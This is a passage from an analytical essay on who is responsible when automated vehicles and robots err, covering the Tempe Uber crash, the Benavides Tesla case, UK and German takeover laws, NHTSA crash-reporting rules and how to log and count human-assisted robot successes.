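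The outcome in Tempe fits Elish's description well. Uber's decisions removed the second operator, the Volvo's emergency brakes and any early alert, yet only Vasquez was convicted of a crime. Her conduct fits less well, because Elish is concerned with people who had little real control, and the NTSB found that Vasquez would probably have had time to act if she had been watching. One can think both that she deserved her sentence and that it drew attention away from Uber. *Benavides* fits worse still, since Tesla's share of the damages was far larger than its share of the fault.

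### Agreeing to supervise

One reply to Matthias is that people can take on responsibility for things they can't predict. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) applied this idea to autonomous weapons, proposing that a senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon did. Vasquez took on a similar but smaller responsibility. She had completed three weeks of training, knew that Uber prohibited phones, and accepted pay for watching the road. She could answer for not looking even if she couldn't predict the software's mistakes.

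Such an agreement is fair only if a person can do the job. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether any backup driver in Vasquez's place could be expected to respond instantly. Blaming general human limits seems right when a driver's mind wanders after an hour of uneventful driving, but those limits excuse much less if the driver starts a television show before leaving the garage. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction deliberate in one passage and a typical effect of complacency in another. How much she was to blame depends largely on which description one accepts.

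McGee had agreed to less than Vasquez had. He was a customer with no special training or pay for supervising a machine, and according to Tesla he had not read the warnings. But he didn't need a contract to know he should watch the road, since every driver has that duty. The victims in both crashes had agreed to nothing, so an agreement between the driver and the company can't settle what either owed them.

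### Foreseeing inattention

Another reply shifts attention to the maker. A company may be unable to predict which trip will go wrong but still have a good idea of how many will. Suppose the system fails dangerously once in 10,000 trips and an operator is looking away 34% of the time, as Vasquez was. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, so the expected number of failures with nobody watching would be

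50,000 × (1/10,000) × 0.34 = 1.7.

If a second person also watched the road, and looked away just as often but independently, this would fall to about 0.6. The failure rate is invented, but the calculation doesn't require knowing what the software will do on any given night. Vasquez's lawyer made the same point when he told the court that the crash was bound to happen eventually.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) use this kind of indirect responsibility to argue that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms caused by machines are nobody's fault, and where someone is at fault, the blame belongs to the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed a machine with an unacceptable level of risk. This answers Matthias if we can say what level of risk is acceptable, but the two sides in *Benavides* disagree about that.

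Tesla's lawyers and the Chamber of Commerce argue that a maker can foresee misuse of almost any product, so foresight alone would make carmakers pay for every reckless driver. They warn that companies would respond by leaving out useful safety features. The objection has force, and Florida law partly accommodates it by judging a design against what was technically possible when the company made it. But the objection is much weaker when a safer alternative is already available. Uber had emergency brakes in the car, cameras pointing at the operator and, until a few months earlier, a second person in the next seat. Whether Tesla had an equally practical alternative in 2019 is much more contested. On foresight alone, the case against Uber looks stronger, but Uber settled before a jury could assign it a percentage of the fault.

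## Laws and records that establish who was in control

After the crashes in Tempe and Key Largo, the authorities treated the person in the driver's seat as the driver, although software had been steering. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would change this for cars that can drive without supervision. While such a car drives itself, a company is responsible for how it drives, and the Act sets out when responsibility returns to the person.

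### The user-in-charge

The Act's scheme covers only cars that can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring them "with a view to immediate intervention". Uber's test car would not have qualified, because it relied on Vasquez to watch the road. Driver assistance such as Autopilot would not qualify either, so its users would remain responsible throughout.

To authorise a car, the transport minister must specify where and in what conditions it may drive itself, and how each self-driving feature is switched on and off. In a later dispute, that specification determines whether the feature was engaged, so the law has a fixed definition for labelling whether the human or the car was in control.

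While the feature is engaged, the "user-in-charge" is the person in the car who is in a position to control it. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that this person must be awake, sober and licensed but doesn't have to watch the road. They may use the car's built-in screen, which will switch off if the car prompts them to take over, but they may not use a phone.

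The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. The UK Parliament extended this immunity to some offences after a takeover, provided the offence results from something the car did earlier and not also from careless driving by the person. Suppose the car enters a 30 mph zone at 45 mph, and the person takes over and brakes immediately. They are speeding for a few seconds, but the car caused the offence. Someone who assigned blame using only a record of who had control at each moment would blame the wrong party.

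The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the person chooses to leave. It also doesn't protect someone who tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

### When responsibility returns to the person

A car can issue a "transition demand" for the person to take control within a set time, called the transition period. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that period. If the person doesn't respond, the car must alert them again and deal safely with the situation. The person's immunity ends when the period does, even if they never took control, except for an offence that happens because the car failed to deal safely with their lack of response.

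The table applies these rules to an invented transition period of ten seconds.

| Seconds after the demand | What happens | Is the person immune? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The car, still driving itself, runs a red light | Yes |
| 8 | The person took over at 6 seconds and is still braking from the car's excessive speed | Yes |
| 8 | The person took over at 6 seconds and carelessly runs a red light | No |
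| 12 | Nobody has taken over, and the car is speeding | Only if the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response |
| 12 | The person took over at 9 seconds and is still braking from the car's excessive speed | Probably not |

The last row seems harsh, since the person responded in time and the car caused the speeding. But the Act removes the immunity for any offence after the period ends, and the only exception is for someone who failed to take over. A court might read the Act more generously.

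The Act requires the period to be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but doesn't set a length in seconds. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the government has raised the idea of a minimum interval. The draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) leave the transition to other regulations. The minimum length, the number that will matter most to a slow or distracted driver, is therefore still undecided.

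Anyone who claims the immunity in a criminal court must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. The car's records will usually be the best evidence. The government can require companies to collect and share this data, and it will need to, because otherwise an innocent driver might have to rely on a log that only the company can read.

### What the company answers for

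Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, that is generally responsible for making sure the car drives safely and legally. The car commits a "traffic infraction" if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control. Under the Act, this imaginary driver's state of mind is treated as unprovable, so an infraction can include speeding but not an offence that depends on intent.

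After an infraction, the minister can order the company to prevent similar ones, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. The minister can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation. These sanctions are regulatory, so the company does not receive the driving conviction a person might have.

None of these rules on immunity, transition demands or company responsibility is in force in December 2026. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that one part took effect on 1 January 2026, extending the offence of tampering with a vehicle to its self-driving software. Most of the permit scheme for automated passenger services followed on 15 May, according to Simmons & Simmons'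 *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to UK consumers as "self-driving" unless the government has authorised or listed it as such.

Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service in September 2026, under the older private hire rules rather than the new permits. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that these rules require a licensed driver who is ready to intervene and stays legally responsible even while the software drives. These drivers have much the same job as Vasquez had, and the same legal exposure.

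### The German duty to notice

Germany's Road Traffic Act has had rules for takeovers since 2017. A driver may turn their attention away from the road while the car drives itself but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must take over when the car signals them to, or when they should recognize from obvious circumstances that the system can no longer be used as intended. The person who switched the system on is still legally the driver.

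Suppose heavy snow covers the lane markings and the car doesn't issue a transition demand. A German driver should notice the problem and take over, but a British user-in-charge would keep their immunity for the car's driving because there was no demand. The British rule is clearer, and it is fairer to someone the law has allowed to stop watching. The German rule provides a second safeguard when the car fails to detect its own limits, but a court must again decide what an inattentive person should have noticed.

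German law also requires the car to record the time and its position whenever control changes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The record is normally kept for six months, or for three years after an accident. It can show whether the prompt came before the driver acted, but not what the driver could see.

### Thirty seconds before impact

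The US road-safety agency NHTSA collects crash reports without first deciding who was driving. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The order covers both automated driving systems and driver assistance that controls steering and speed together. A failed attempt to switch the automation on during that period also counts.

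A rule that covered only crashes in which the system was engaged at impact would miss crashes like the one in Tempe, where Vasquez switched off the system just before impact. It would also reward a manufacturer whose software disengaged whenever a collision became unavoidable. With a 30-second window, software travelling at Tempe speeds would have to disengage about 600 metres before impact to avoid the rule, and a person would usually still have time to act at that distance. The window also avoids arguments about divided control, because a crash like the one in *Benavides* could be reported without first deciding whether the driver had taken charge by pressing the accelerator.

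The 2025 amendment kept the window but reduced the reporting requirements. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance just because a vehicle was towed away, but they must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they generally have to report minor crashes only if the expected property damage exceeds $1,000, although some crashes below that threshold still count, such as those involving no other vehicle. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes earlier speculation that the new administration would repeal the order.

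A crash can be reportable without being the automation's fault. A company may have to report a crash in which another driver hit a robotaxi waiting at a red light, or one in which a driver took over, drove normally for 25 seconds and then hit something through carelessness. Companies must also report crashes they know of only from a news story or a lawsuit, before checking the facts. These broad rules help NHTSA find crashes that deserve further investigation, but the number of reports would be a misleading count of the automation's failures.

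The public version may not show who was at fault either, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. If NHTSA agrees, the public may learn that the automation was engaged within the window but not whether the person or the software made the mistake.

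### A wrong answer from a remote adviser

The rules so far mostly concern a person who can take the wheel. Suppose instead that a driverless robotaxi stops at a temporary traffic light and can't tell whether it is red. It sends its camera images to an adviser in an office, who wrongly answers "green", and the car drives through the red light.

Under the UK Act, the adviser can't be the user-in-charge because they were not in the car. They probably weren't controlling it either, since the Act defines control as control of the vehicle's motion, and the adviser only answered a question rather than steering the car as a remote operator might. The car was therefore probably still driving itself and committed a traffic infraction, even though a person made the decisive mistake.

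The Act allows for a separate, licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a user-in-charge. If the adviser works for this operator, the self-driving entity escapes sanctions for the infraction only if the operator's breach of its licensing rules was the sole cause. One honest mistake by a well-trained adviser might not breach any rule, in which case the self-driving entity would still be responsible for the infraction. If the operator broke a rule but the software also contributed, the minister could sanction both companies. Unlike the jury in *Benavides*, the minister would not have to assign each a percentage of fault.

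Whether the software contributed depends on what else it could have done. Suppose the adviser misreads one light in 200 and the car misreads one in 20. Following the adviser is sensible, and this car made the right decision even though the result was bad. But if the errors were independent and the car moved only when both readings were green, it would run one red light in 4,000. It would have to request another reading about once in every 18 checks. The extra requests might be worthwhile, although in practice glare on the camera could make both the car and the adviser misread the same light.

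A 2021 amendment to German law provides for a remote "technical supervisor" who can approve or specify manoeuvres for a driverless car. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and put itself in a low-risk state, usually by stopping. If the car could have recognised the danger but carried out the manoeuvre anyway, part of the failure would therefore be the car's.

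NHTSA's reporting order would require a report only if the incident led to a crash, so it would miss the case where nobody was on the crossing road, although the agency can investigate incidents without a crash. A control-source label wouldn't help much either, because it would record the car as acting throughout, and training on that label could lead the car to give good advice too little weight. The log should also include the question put to the adviser, the images the adviser saw, the answer and the car's own estimate.

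### What a useful log contains

Two robotics surveys from October 2026 explain why an outcome alone is a poor record. *Physical AI* describes a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The log shows a missed grasp, but the cause could be an outdated position estimate, a poor choice of grasp or a late movement. Engineers need evidence from each component to tell these apart. Luo and colleagues add that different causes call for changes to different parts of the system, such as the policy, the robot's model of contact or its stored recovery methods. They also warn that an automatic success check can miss what its sensors don't detect, and that training can then reinforce the error.

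The log of a task with handoffs should record who acted, what the policy had proposed, why control changed, and which outcomes can fairly be used to judge each decision. The table shows such a log for the jammed part.

| Step | Who acted | Policy's proposal | Action carried out | Why control changed | Evidence about the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Learner | Sloppy grasp | Sloppy grasp | – | The jam, but not the final success |
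| Freeing the part | Overseer | Push harder | Back the part out | The part jammed | None, because nobody tried the proposal |
| Insertion | Learner | Insert | Insert | The part was free | The final success |

Many systems store only the action carried out, so the action the learner proposed is lost. Without that proposal, engineers can't tell whether the overseer corrected a mistake or repeated what the learner was about to do. The recorded reason for a change of control shows whether the takeover followed a mistake or only a change of mind.

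Filling in the last column requires a judgement about which results the learner's own actions produced, which a sensor can't supply directly. Engineers should record the rule they used to make that judgement, so that someone else can apply a different one to the same data. A court may need the overseer's skill and reaction time as evidence even if the training method ignores both.

### Counting assisted successes

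*Physical AI* defines autonomy by how far a robot depends on human help to carry out a task, recover from problems and keep operating. A success after a human takes over is little evidence of autonomy, so it should be counted separately. Suppose that in 200 attempts at a job, a robot succeeds alone 120 times, succeeds with help 60 times and fails without help 20 times. Counting every success gives a rate of 90%, which measures the combined performance of the robot and its overseer.

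The robot's own success rate is between 60% and 90%, provided it would behave the same way with nobody watching. Counting the assisted successes as failures gives 60%, which assumes that every rescue was necessary. Counting them as the robot's own gives 90%, which assumes that none was. Letting some failing attempts run to the end, as Fang and colleagues did, would narrow the range.

Counting every assisted success as a failure would also give a company a reason to discourage its staff from stepping in. *Physical AI* warns that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or stop it from finishing the job. Reporting assisted successes separately lets a customer see how much help the robot needs without penalising the overseer for providing it.
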